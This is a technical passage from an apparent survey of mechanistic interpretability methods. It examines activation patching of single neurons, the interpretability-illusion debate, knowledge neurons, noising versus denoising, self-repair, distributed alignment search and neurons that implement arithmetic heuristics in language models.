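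MLP layers allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, W_out maps 3,072 hidden neurons to 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden vector have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues call these directions causally disconnected. Their test removes the disconnected part of v and patches along what is left. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on variation in the hidden vector that doesn't affect the layer's output.

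They applied the test to the sentences about John and Mary in which GPT-2 small has to predict the name that appears only once. The two prompts in each pair differed in which name came first. The researchers looked for a direction that carried this order in layer 8's MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and for another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name after the patch.

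| What they patched | Hidden neurons of the MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

One direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although the whole layer had a slightly negative one. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its disconnected part was removed. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. For the residual stream, the disconnected part was the part that does not affect where the three name-mover heads attend.

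Overfitting cannot explain the effect in the MLP layer, because the test sentences used new names and templates. But the researchers found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Since a random layer has learned nothing about the order of names, finding an effective direction in a trained layer is no evidence that the layer has learned anything about it.

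### The reply, and what it means for single neurons

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test also rejects good explanations. Wu and colleagues apply it to neuron 3 of the small network, the neuron that carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

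That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. The patch formula requires a length of 1, and rescaling the remainder gives (0, 0.89, 0.45). Patching along that vector changes the output from 1 to 5, which restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the vector and expect this to make the problem worse, but in this network it removes their counterexample. It also removes the network's value as a test case. The network has only one output, so only one direction affects it. The remainder of the illusory direction points the same way, so after rescaling, the illusory direction passes the test as well as the real one.

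Wu and colleagues also question the experiment on names. Patching the direction in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 small started with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, a considerable effect for one direction. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too succeeded in about 4% of cases in the MLP layer, and in 70% in the residual stream. The two groups therefore agree that this MLP layer hardly carries the order of the names, but disagree about whether to call the direction's effect an illusion or a fact about distributed representations.

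A neuron sweep doesn't search for directions. It tests coordinates that were there from the start, but these can show the same pattern. Suppose two units change by (1, −1) between the prompts, and raising either by 1 raises the logit difference by 1. Patching the first has an effect of 1, patching the second has an effect of −1, and patching both has none. The first coordinate can be written as

(1, 0) = ½ (1, −1) + ½ (1, 1).

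The units vary along (1, −1), but a change in that direction does not affect the answer. A change along (1, 1) would, but the units do not vary that way. The first coordinate is therefore half disconnected and half dormant, like the direction in the small network.

Whether the effect of patching a unit is misleading depends on the kind of unit. A hidden neuron has its own input weights and passes through the nonlinearity separately. On the counterfactual prompt, it does add its column to the residual stream with the patched strength, and another neuron happens to offset it. The neuron's contribution is therefore real, even if the layer as a whole contributes nothing. An output dimension is less clearly a separate part, since a rotation of the residual stream could replace these two coordinates with one that varies between prompts and another that affects the output.

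A sweep over neurons also has far less freedom than a search over directions. In GPT-2 small, a sweep chooses among 3,072 fixed candidates per layer, while a search can adjust 3,072 numbers to produce the desired effect. The argument of Makelov and colleagues therefore applies only partly to single neurons. Ranking neurons by effect still favours those whose contributions other neurons cancel, so it makes sense to compare the top neuron's effect with that of patching the whole layer. If the neuron has an effect of 0.5 and the layer has none, the neuron does not explain why the model answers the two prompts differently.

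Removing the disconnected part is a less useful check for a hidden neuron. In GPT-2 small, about three quarters of the squared length of an average neuron's axis is disconnected, because the layer has four times as many hidden neurons as output dimensions. What remains still adds the neuron's own column to the residual stream, but the amount also depends on changes in many other neurons, so a neuron could fail this test because of those changes.

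### States the model never reaches

No input to the small network can produce the patched vector (3, 2, 1), because neuron 2 is always zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often move a network's internal values outside their natural distribution. This shift may be harmless or may distort the conclusion, depending on how the rest of the network responds.

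Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together, with activations (z_1, z_2) of (0, 0) on the original prompt and (4, 4) on the counterfactual one. Patching only the first gives (4, 0), a combination that never occurs naturally. If a later neuron computes ReLU(z_1 − 2), its value is 2, as it would be on the counterfactual prompt, so the unusual combination doesn't distort it. But if a later neuron computes ReLU(z_1 − z_2 − 1), its value is 0 on both real prompts and 3 after the patch. If that neuron raises the score of the counterfactual answer, the effect the sweep measures for the first neuron will depend on a pathway the model doesn't use on these prompts.

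A researcher can look for such pathways by recording the later hidden neurons during the patched run and comparing each with its range on real prompts of the same kind. In the example, a value of 3 would stand out because the neuron is always 0 on those prompts. The researcher can then repeat the patch while holding the out-of-range neurons at their original values, to measure how much of the effect passed through them. If most of the effect remains, the unusual state probably did not matter. If it disappears, the effect is real but is only weak evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer.

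The check can miss an unusual combination of later neurons if each one stays within its usual range, just as 4 and 0 are both ordinary values in the example. With thousands of neurons per layer, a few will also exceed their recorded range by chance on any new prompt, so the researcher needs to compare the patched runs with unpatched runs on fresh prompts.

### Knowledge neurons

Several of these problems arise in the dispute over whether single neurons store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces the idea to Geva and colleagues, who in 2021 were among the first to describe MLP layers as a kind of memory. In their account, the layer's first matrix holds keys, which respond to patterns in the text, and its second holds values, which alter the prediction. Some of the patterns were quite shallow, such as periods of time that end with the letter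 "a". In 2022, Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" and claimed that MLP layers also store facts, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Meng and colleagues then developed a more intricate version of the idea, using the mediation method that Finlayson and colleagues had applied to grammar.

The 2024 critique calls Dai and colleagues' claim ambitious and disputes that such patterns amount to knowledge. This distinction affects what an experiment has to show. Suppose a neuron responds to the words "capital" and "Canada" close together and raises the score of "Ottawa". Suppressing it would consistently make the model worse at completing "The capital of Canada is". But the neuron might have no effect on "Canada's parliament meets in" or on a question about which country Ottawa governs. In that case, it would carry an association between words, and the model's other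 uses of the fact would depend on something else.

Supporters can point out that editing MLP layers changes the facts a model states. ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues also published in 2022, replaces W_out with W_out + a bᵀ, where a and b are vectors chosen for the new fact. This adds (b · h) a to the layer's output, which is a multiple of one fixed vector, as in a patch along a direction. Makelov and colleagues used this similarity to ask whether a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the new answer's probability hardly rose.

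An edit can therefore work by opening a pathway the model did not use before, in a layer that never held the fact. This would explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that ROME also succeeds in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. The result concerns edits to whole matrices, so it does not refute the claim about individual neurons, but it means that successful editing is not an argument for that claim.

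To show that a neuron is a knowledge neuron, an experiment would have to test its normal behaviour across many uses of the fact. Patching its activation from a prompt about Canada into one about France should change the answer from Paris to Ottawa however the question is worded, and should also affect questions that depend on the capital without naming it. The patch should not change answers about currency or largest city. If it changes those as well as the capital, the neuron may encode the country's identity rather than its capital, and the model could use that identity to recall many facts.

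## Testing neurons together when a computation is distributed

A sweep changes only one neuron at a time, so neurons that share a computation may each score close to zero even though together they determine the answer. Each may instead score as if it produced the whole effect alone.

### Three toy circuits

Suppose that on the original prompt some neurons have the value 1 and the logit difference Y is 6, and that on the altered prompt these neurons and Y are all 0. In an OR circuit, Y is 6 if at least one of two neurons is at 1. In an AND circuit, Y is 6 only if both are at 1. In a sum circuit, a thousand neurons each add 0.006 to Y. The table gives the effects of noising (putting a value from the altered prompt into the original run) and denoising (the reverse).

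| Circuit | Noising one neuron | Denoising one neuron | Patching all its neurons, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| AND | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Sum of 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 6 |

Noising one neuron of the OR circuit doesn't change Y because the other neuron still keeps it at 6, so a noising sweep ranks both neurons last. Denoising one neuron of the AND circuit doesn't change Y because the other neuron is still at 0. Denoising the OR neurons or noising the AND neurons one at a time reveals both, but each neuron scores the full 6 logits, so their scores add up to twice the real effect.

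Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND circuits where one component depends on another, and OR circuits where components work in parallel as backups. In one of their invented examples, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising finds the words, the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its value on the original prompt already includes the head's contribution. A neuron can therefore look sufficient on its own just because it comes last in a chain.

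Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose searching with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. If only noising finds a connection between components, the connection belongs to an AND circuit. If only denoising finds it, it belongs to an OR circuit, and if both find it, it belongs to a sum. The two searches need comparable cut-offs, because a stricter cut-off for denoising will make parts of a sum look like parts of an AND circuit.

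Neither direction helps much with the sum circuit. With 50 pairs, as in the earlier example, the standard error is 0.028 logits, almost five times the true effect of 0.006. In a layer of 16,384 hidden neurons, the top tenth of the ranking would contain about 140 of the circuit's thousand neurons, compared with 100 in a random tenth. It would take more than 20,000 pairs for one of these neurons to reach the Bonferroni threshold. Patching the whole layer, however, shows the full effect of 6 logits at once. When a layer has a large effect but none of its neurons has a strong effect in either direction, that is a sign that many neurons share the computation.

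Real neurons are rarely all-or-nothing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes two neurons that both push a later one along a curve that levels off. For example, let

Y = 6 / (1 + e^(2.5 − 5(z_1 + z_2))).

Noising either neuron has an effect of 0.45, while denoising either has an effect of 5.09. Attribution patching would estimate the noising effect at only 0.02, because the curve is nearly flat when both neurons are at 1.

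### Why noising and denoising disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the two effects always differ by a term that anyone can measure:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

As before, a is the original prompt, a′ is the altered one, and M(a) and M(a′) are the unit's values on them. The formula uses four runs, two without a patch and one patched run in each direction. The interaction is how much larger the unit's effect is when the rest of the model processes a than when it processes a′. It is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6 in the OR circuit, 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6 in the AND circuit, and 6 − 0.006 − 5.994 + 0 = 0 in the sum circuit. For the curve that levels off, it is −4.64, because the unit's effect is 5.09 when the rest of the model processes a′ and 0.45 when it processes a. As the sum circuit shows, an interaction of zero does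 not mean that one neuron performs the computation alone.

The interaction comes from nonlinearity in the later layers. Let h be what the unit adds to the residual stream on the original prompt and r everything else in the stream at that point, with h′ and r′ for the altered prompt. The later layers turn the stream into Y through some function Ψ, so the four runs give Ψ(r + h), Ψ(r′ + h), Ψ(r + h′) and Ψ(r′ + h′). If Ψ is affine, meaning that it multiplies the stream by fixed weights w and adds a constant, then

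interaction = w · [(r + h) − (r′ + h) − (r + h′) + (r′ + h′)] = 0.

For a smooth Ψ that is not affine, Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive

interaction = (h − h′)ᵀ H (r − r′),

where H contains the second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. These describe how quickly the slope of Ψ changes. The interaction is therefore small if the unit hardly changes between the prompts, if everything else hardly changes, or if the later layers are nearly affine in that region.

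Their proof covers attention heads and whole MLP layers, but the same steps work for one hidden neuron if r includes the other neurons in its layer. For hidden neuron j, h − h′ is the change in its value times its column c_j. This vector is usually small, which makes both the interaction and the neuron's effect small, so the interaction can still be as large relative to the effect as it is for a head. For a ranking, the important quantity is how much the slope of Y along c_j differs between the two prompts.

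Attribution patching estimates the noising effect from the gradient on the original prompt and the denoising effect from the gradient on the altered one, so two backward passes give a rough estimate of the interaction for every neuron. The estimate is rough because a neuron whose own effect levels off has different slopes at its two activation values even without any interaction. For the top candidates, measuring the exact interaction takes only one more patched run per neuron and prompt pair than noising alone.

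### How far the two rankings can diverge

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its average noising effect and again by its average denoising effect, then calculated the rank correlation.

| Task | Altered prompt | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Singular and plural switched | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| John and Mary | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
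| Gender bias | "Man" or "woman" for a profession | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| John and Mary | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| John and Mary | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | Year ending replaced by 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They explain the high correlations by the similarity of the prompts, which is consistent with the formula. Symmetry may also contribute, since the average noising and denoising effects are equal when a sample contains every pair in both orders. In the agreement task and the task with swapped names, either prompt could serve as the original, so even large interactions may have averaged out. Averaging the absolute values of the interactions would show whether they are small.

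When the altered prompt contains three unrelated names, the name mover L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9) has a denoising effect of +2.575 but a noising effect of only +0.294, because its interaction is −2.281. It ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Another name mover, L9H6, ranks second by denoising at +1.085 but third from last by noising at −0.473, so noising alone would suggest that it works against the right name. L5H5, a head that helps detect the repeated name, has a large noising effect (+1.082) but almost no denoising effect (+0.020), because no name occurs twice in the altered prompt and its signal is therefore not useful to later heads.

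All these experiments used attention heads, not neurons. The theorem implies that neuron rankings can diverge in the same way, but it doesn't show how often they do. The agreement circuits of about 200 hidden neurons come from the kind of task on which the two rankings of heads matched most closely, so the circuits' success may not carry over to tasks with less similar prompts.

### Effects of groups

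When a researcher patches two units A and B together, the noising effect is

effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + cross-interaction(A, B).

The cross-interaction is +6 for the two neurons of the OR circuit and −6 for those of the AND circuit. A larger group has one such term for every subset of two or more neurons. A group of 20 neurons therefore has 1,048,555 terms, and a sweep over single neurons measures none of them.

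The closest evidence to MLP neurons comes from ablating whole MLP layers in GPT-2 small as it completes a range of years. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the MLP layer of block 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating that of block 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two layers partly substitute for each other, so testing them separately understates their importance. In contrast, ablating the MLP layer of block 0 together with any one of the next three lowered the score by 0.286 to 0.391 less than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if those layers depend on its output.

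Ablating more units can do less damage. Earlier work had identified a circuit of 26 heads for the John-and-Mary task. Replacing the outputs of these 26 with their values from the altered prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing all 144 did less damage in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, so ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raised the difference by 1.08.

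Faithfulness scores for sets of neurons have the same problem. They depend on the joint effect of everything outside the set, including all the interactions among the excluded neurons, so adding a neuron may change the score by an amount that depends on which other neurons are already in the set.

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, report an AND-like pattern for whole residual-stream vectors. They gave the OLMo-2 models a query without its instruction, then patched in the vector from the end of the instruction at one or two layers. When the instruction was to say whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together helped much more than expected from patching each alone. Their main measure, one divided by the answer's rank, exaggerates such differences. If one patch moves an answer from rank 100 to rank 10, the measure rises by 0.09, and if two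 patches move it from rank 100 to rank 1, the measure rises by 0.99. But they saw the same pattern in the answer's logit, so the measure probably doesn't fully explain it.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a model sometimes compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model that was completing factual statements. One was the layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's logit if later layers stay the same. The other was the change in that logit when they ablated the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be larger because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and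 late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and some ablations raised the correct answer's logit.

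Part of this repair requires no other component to take over. Let S be the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, and S′ the same number after the ablation. If no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and the stream becomes slightly shorter, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the head looks about 40% less important than if we measured its direct effect alone. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider this figure imprecise.

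MLP neurons account for some of the remaining repair. In Pythia-160M, the neuron in the last MLP layer that repaired the most usually suppressed the correct token before the ablation and suppressed it less afterwards. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes partly cancelled out. The repairing neurons also differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens, so an average over many prompts would hide most of them.

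These experiments show neurons compensating for a missing head rather than a model compensating for a missing neuron, but normalisation responds to any patch. For small patches, its response is proportional to the neuron's contribution, so it can distort a neuron's measured effect by as large a percentage as it distorts a head's. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during ablation. They also point out that repair is usually partial and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the strongest should still stand out. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, and a sweep over thousands of neurons with small effects includes many of them.

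### Redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller places self-repair among older puzzles about causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at once, neither throw made a difference on its own, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the OR circuit is an example. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. This is called preemption, and backup components are similar because they would produce the effect if the main component were removed.

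Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination. A researcher can ablate the neurons already found, run the sweep again, and see which others now matter. Under overdetermination, the first sweep may find nothing to ablate. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that redundant components usually add to each other's effects, which leaves each one measurable. He still objects to treating a few missed neurons as harmless, because if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, sweeps will consistently miss those kinds. As a partial remedy, he recommends switching on inactive neurons as well as ablating active ones. This extends the idea of denoising to cases without a matched pair of prompts.

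A sweep can also miss the early steps of a computation. Neuron A may strongly affect neuron B, and B may strongly affect the answer, but patching A may barely change the answer because A also triggers something that cancels B's effect.

Measuring effects on B instead of on the answer can find such neurons, and so more of the mechanism, but it also picks up more incidental detail. Mueller did this with SAE features in Pythia-70M. Earlier work had found a feature in layer 3 that helps continue numbered lists, but had not shown how the model computes it. Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation and found upstream features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and rising sequences. Others responded to numbers inside citations, and these probably reflect the sampled texts more than how the model counts.

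### Searching for sets of neurons

Testing every combination of neurons is impossible, because even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. The table compares five alternatives for the 16,384 hidden neurons of one GPT-J layer, at one token and for one pair of prompts.

| Method | Patched runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k: rank neurons singly, then patch the best k together | 16,384, plus one for each k | Neurons with no effect on their own |
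| Greedy: keep adding the neuron that most increases the joint effect, up to 100 | 1.6 million | Neurons that matter only once a partner has changed too |
| All pairs | 134 million | Groups of three or more that work only together |
| Ablate everything outside a proposed set | One per set | Spare copies outside the set |
| Learn a direction across neurons | One training run per hypothesis and number of directions | Variables that the hypothesis leaves out |

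Vig and colleagues used both top-k and greedy selection on attention heads in their study of gender bias. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 heads matched the effect of patching all 144. The other 134 may still matter, since some could raise the effect while others lower it by the same amount.

Top-k selection may fill the set with neurons that duplicate each other, which greedy selection avoids. But noising either neuron of an OR circuit alone has no effect, so greedy selection has no basis for picking either one first. A search that starts from the full model and removes parts can remove one neuron of an OR circuit without loss, but the other then becomes essential and stays. Chen and colleagues conclude that such searches recover only part of an OR circuit. The part that remains depends on the order of removal, so two runs can give different circuits for the same model.

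Testing all neuron pairs on one prompt pair would take about two hours on a processor that could sweep all of GPT-J's hidden neurons over 1,200 prompt pairs in nine hours. Limiting the search to the top 1,000 neurons reduces the number of runs to 499,500, but leaves out any neuron that has no effect alone. Testing pairs can also miss interactions that appear only in larger groups. In the John-and-Mary task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a cross-interaction of only 0.008 between the backup head L11H2 and the strongest name mover, L9H9. When they ablated all three name movers together, it was 0.596, and L11H2 switched from hurting the answer to helping it. They could test these heads as a group because earlier researchers had already identified their function, which has rarely been done for neurons.

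When another method has proposed a set, ablating everything outside it is a useful check. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest fully faithful circuit keeps only one branch of each OR circuit, while the smallest complete one keeps only one branch of each AND circuit. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore discard backups, and only a test of completeness would reveal them.

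### Learning directions across neurons

If a computation is spread over many neurons, a researcher can also look for a combination of neurons that carries it. The best-known method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher first hypothesizes a small algorithm, such as "compute whether p is true, compute whether q is true, then check whether both are". DAS then searches for directions in a layer that behave like the algorithm's intermediate variables.

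Their example is a network with two inputs, 1 for true and 0 for false, and two neurons:

h_1 = 0.94p − 0.34q, h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network answers "true" if h_1 + h_2 is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. To test whether neuron 1 carries p, we run the network on p = 0, q = 1 and patch in neuron 1's value from p = 1, q = 1. If the neuron carried p, the answer would become "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we take the value from p = 1, q = 0 instead, the sum is 0.94 + 0.94 = 1.88 and the answer becomes "true". The neuron's value mixes p with q, so the result of the patch also depends on q, which we didn't mean to change.

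Rotating the two neurons' values by 20° undoes the mixing. One rotated coordinate then equals p and the other equals q, and swapping either gives the right answer every time. DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until patches produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. If the columns of V are the learned directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, the patched vector is

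h + V Vᵀ(h′ − h).

With a single column, this is the formula for patching along one direction. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of patches for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), testing possible matches between variables and parts of a network one by one takes a lot of computation, and gradient descent makes the search practical. The original method still required trying different numbers of directions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced these trials with a mask, so that the number is learned during training.

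DAS could find all three toy circuits, since a single direction can change every neuron in a circuit at once. But as with a rotation of the residual stream, one direction can always reproduce the whole layer's effect for a single pair of prompts. The method is therefore informative only if the same directions work for many pairs, including pairs not used in training. Even then, a learned direction can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed. Mueller adds that you can't tell from a low score what is wrong with the hypothesis, and that searching within one layer can miss backups in other layers.

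Geiger and colleagues achieved 100% accuracy on two tasks, but the results have different implications. In the first task, a small network received two pairs of items and decided whether both pairs matched or neither did. DAS found directions for "the first two match" and "the last two match", and the researchers could not break these down into representations of the separate items. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "animal". DAS found a part of the vector that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether the first word implies the second, but this part consisted of two smaller parts, each holding the identity of one word. The patches changed the answer as the hypothesis predicted, even though the model had not yet worked out the relation between the words at that point.

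## Working out what an influential neuron computes

Patching measures how much a neuron affects the answer, not what the neuron computes. To establish that a neuron signals, for example, a sum between 150 and 180, a researcher has to find out which inputs activate it and how its activation affects the answer, then make a prediction and test it.

### From an effect to a prediction

For arithmetic, the researcher can run the model on every pair of operands in some range and plot the neuron's value on a grid, with one operand on each axis. Addition with operands from 0 to 99 takes 10,000 prompts. The pattern on the grid indicates what the neuron responds to.

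| Pattern on the grid | Property that the neuron's value follows |
|---|---|
| Vertical bands | The first operand |
| Horizontal bands | The second operand |
| One diagonal band from upper left to lower right | A range of sums |
| Parallel diagonals, one for every tenth sum | The last digit of the sum |
| A triangle in the upper right of every 10-by-10 square | A carry from the units |

The next step is to read the neuron's output column. Let u_t be the row of the model's final matrix that produces the logit of token t. Ignoring the last normalisation, hidden neuron j directly adds

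z_j (u_t · c_j)

to that logit. Listing the tokens with the highest u_t · c_j shows which answers the neuron promotes when its value is positive. Researchers call this way of reading a vector the logit lens. It leaves out everything the neuron does through later layers, so it is more reliable near the end of the model than near the beginning.

Suppose a neuron has the value 4 when a sum lies between 150 and 180 and 0 otherwise, and u_t · c_j is 0.05 for the numbers from 150 to 180 and 0 for all others. The neuron then adds 0.2 to the logits of those numbers when it is active. On "90 plus 70", setting it to zero should lower the logit of 160 by 0.2 relative to that of 140 but leave the difference between the logits of 160 and 170 unchanged. On "20 plus 30", setting it to zero should do nothing, while raising it to 4 should raise the logit of every number from 150 to 180 relative to that of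 50. If the logit of 300 rises just as much, the neuron favours large numbers in general and the description is wrong. If these predictions hold, the description still needs testing on new wording and on text unrelated to sums.

### Neurons that respond to arithmetic patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) worked out what hundreds of neurons per layer respond to in four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", without solved examples, and patched in values from random calculations with different results. Since the two calculations can differ in both operands and the operator, the patching effect alone doesn't show which of these a neuron carries.

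In Llama 3 8B, a probe could recover the correct answer at the last token only from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers focused on the hidden neurons of the later MLP layers. They ranked the neurons separately for each operation, because roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation were not important for any other. Faithfulness was high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer, and replaced the rest with their means.

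High faithfulness does not guarantee correct answers here, because Nikankin and colleagues based the measure on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the ratio is 0.95, but the model still gives the wrong answer. As in the agreement studies, mean ablation also preserves whatever the ablated neurons contribute equally to all prompts.

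The grids of many top neurons had recognisable patterns. Neuron 12,439 of layer 24 had high values on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output column promoted the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to remainders, for example when the first operand was even, or to an operand within some range. The researchers call each such rule a heuristic, and they call it direct if the neuron responds to a pattern in both operands and its column promotes the matching results. Neurons that respond to only one operand often promote no particular result, so the logit lens is of little use for them. Their outputs probably serve as inputs to later layers.

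To classify neurons automatically, the researchers multiplied each neuron's value on each prompt by the logit that its column gives to the correct answer. They assigned a heuristic to a neuron if the prompts with the highest products had an overlap above 0.6 with the prompts that fit the heuristic. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation.

The 91% is hard to judge without a baseline. On average, half the prompts in a random list would match the heuristic "even first operand" by chance, but very few would match "result between 150 and 180". Each neuron could also match any of several heuristics. Classifying the same number of low-ranked neurons would show how much of the 91% depends on the neurons' importance to arithmetic.

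Arora and colleagues found similar neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit, they looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated sums ending in that digit from other sums. They measured the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a neuron's score is higher on a randomly chosen sum with that last digit than on one without it. An uninformative neuron has an AUROC of 0.5, and for each of the ten digits they found a neuron at 0.9 or above, or at 0.1 or below. Chance can't explain values this far from 0.5, because with 1,000 sums in one group and 9,000 in the other, the standard error is only about 0.01.

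However, an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't show which property the neuron follows. Consider a neuron that responds equally to sums ending in 2 and in 7, and less to all others. When we test it for 7, its response to a sum ending in 7 ties with its response to one ninth of the other sums and is higher than its response to the remaining eight ninths. Its AUROC is therefore 8/9 + ½ × 1/9, or 0.94, even though it responds equally to 27 and 32. The full grid shows the difference, since diagonals appear at every fifth sum instead of every tenth.

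### How the heuristics add up to an answer

No neuron of this kind can determine the answer alone. Suppose three neurons are active on "226 − 68 =". One adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to those from 140 to 165, and a third adds 1 to those of all numbers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, is raised by all three. If we remove the third neuron, 158 is tied with every other number from 150 to 165, and if we remove the second, it is tied with 168 and 178. In a real model, each neuron adds much less than 1, so many neurons have to raise the same answer's logit before it is clearly the highest.

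Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by setting all neurons of one heuristic to zero. They compared 100 prompts that fit the heuristic with 100 that did not, all of which the model normally completes correctly. On average, accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 percentage points from 95%, and by less on the others. They attribute the model's remaining accuracy partly to the other heuristics that apply to each prompt. Some neurons also fail to activate on prompts that fit their pattern.

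The comparison uses the same neurons on both sets of prompts, so they serve as their own control. But part of the difference follows from how the researchers classified the neurons. They looked for neurons that are active and promote the correct answer on fitting prompts, so zeroing them should do more damage there. Checking which wrong answers the model gives would be a stricter test. If the researchers remove the neurons for results between 150 and 180, the wrong answers should tend to fall outside that range, and if they remove the neurons for the last digit, the wrong answers should be close to the right one.

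In a second experiment, they used each prompt's operands and result to determine which heuristics should apply, then ablated the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at earlier stages of training. At those earlier stages, the neurons that already had their final heuristics supplied, on average, 79% of the total contribution from all heuristic neurons.

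A good account of how the model adds should also explain its mistakes. The prompts it answered incorrectly had slightly more applicable neurons than those it answered correctly, but on average these neurons added a little less to the logit of the correct answer. This supports the account only weakly, because the model's answer also depends on how much the same neurons add to the logits of competing numbers. If the neurons cause the mistakes, they should usually add more in total to the logit of the model's wrong answer than to that of the right one.

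In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng takes a similar view of multiplication, based on studying how models learn rather than their neurons. Deng argues that models first learn easy shortcuts that need few input tokens and later add more complex patterns, without learning the general procedure.

### Comparing neurons with and without an attention head

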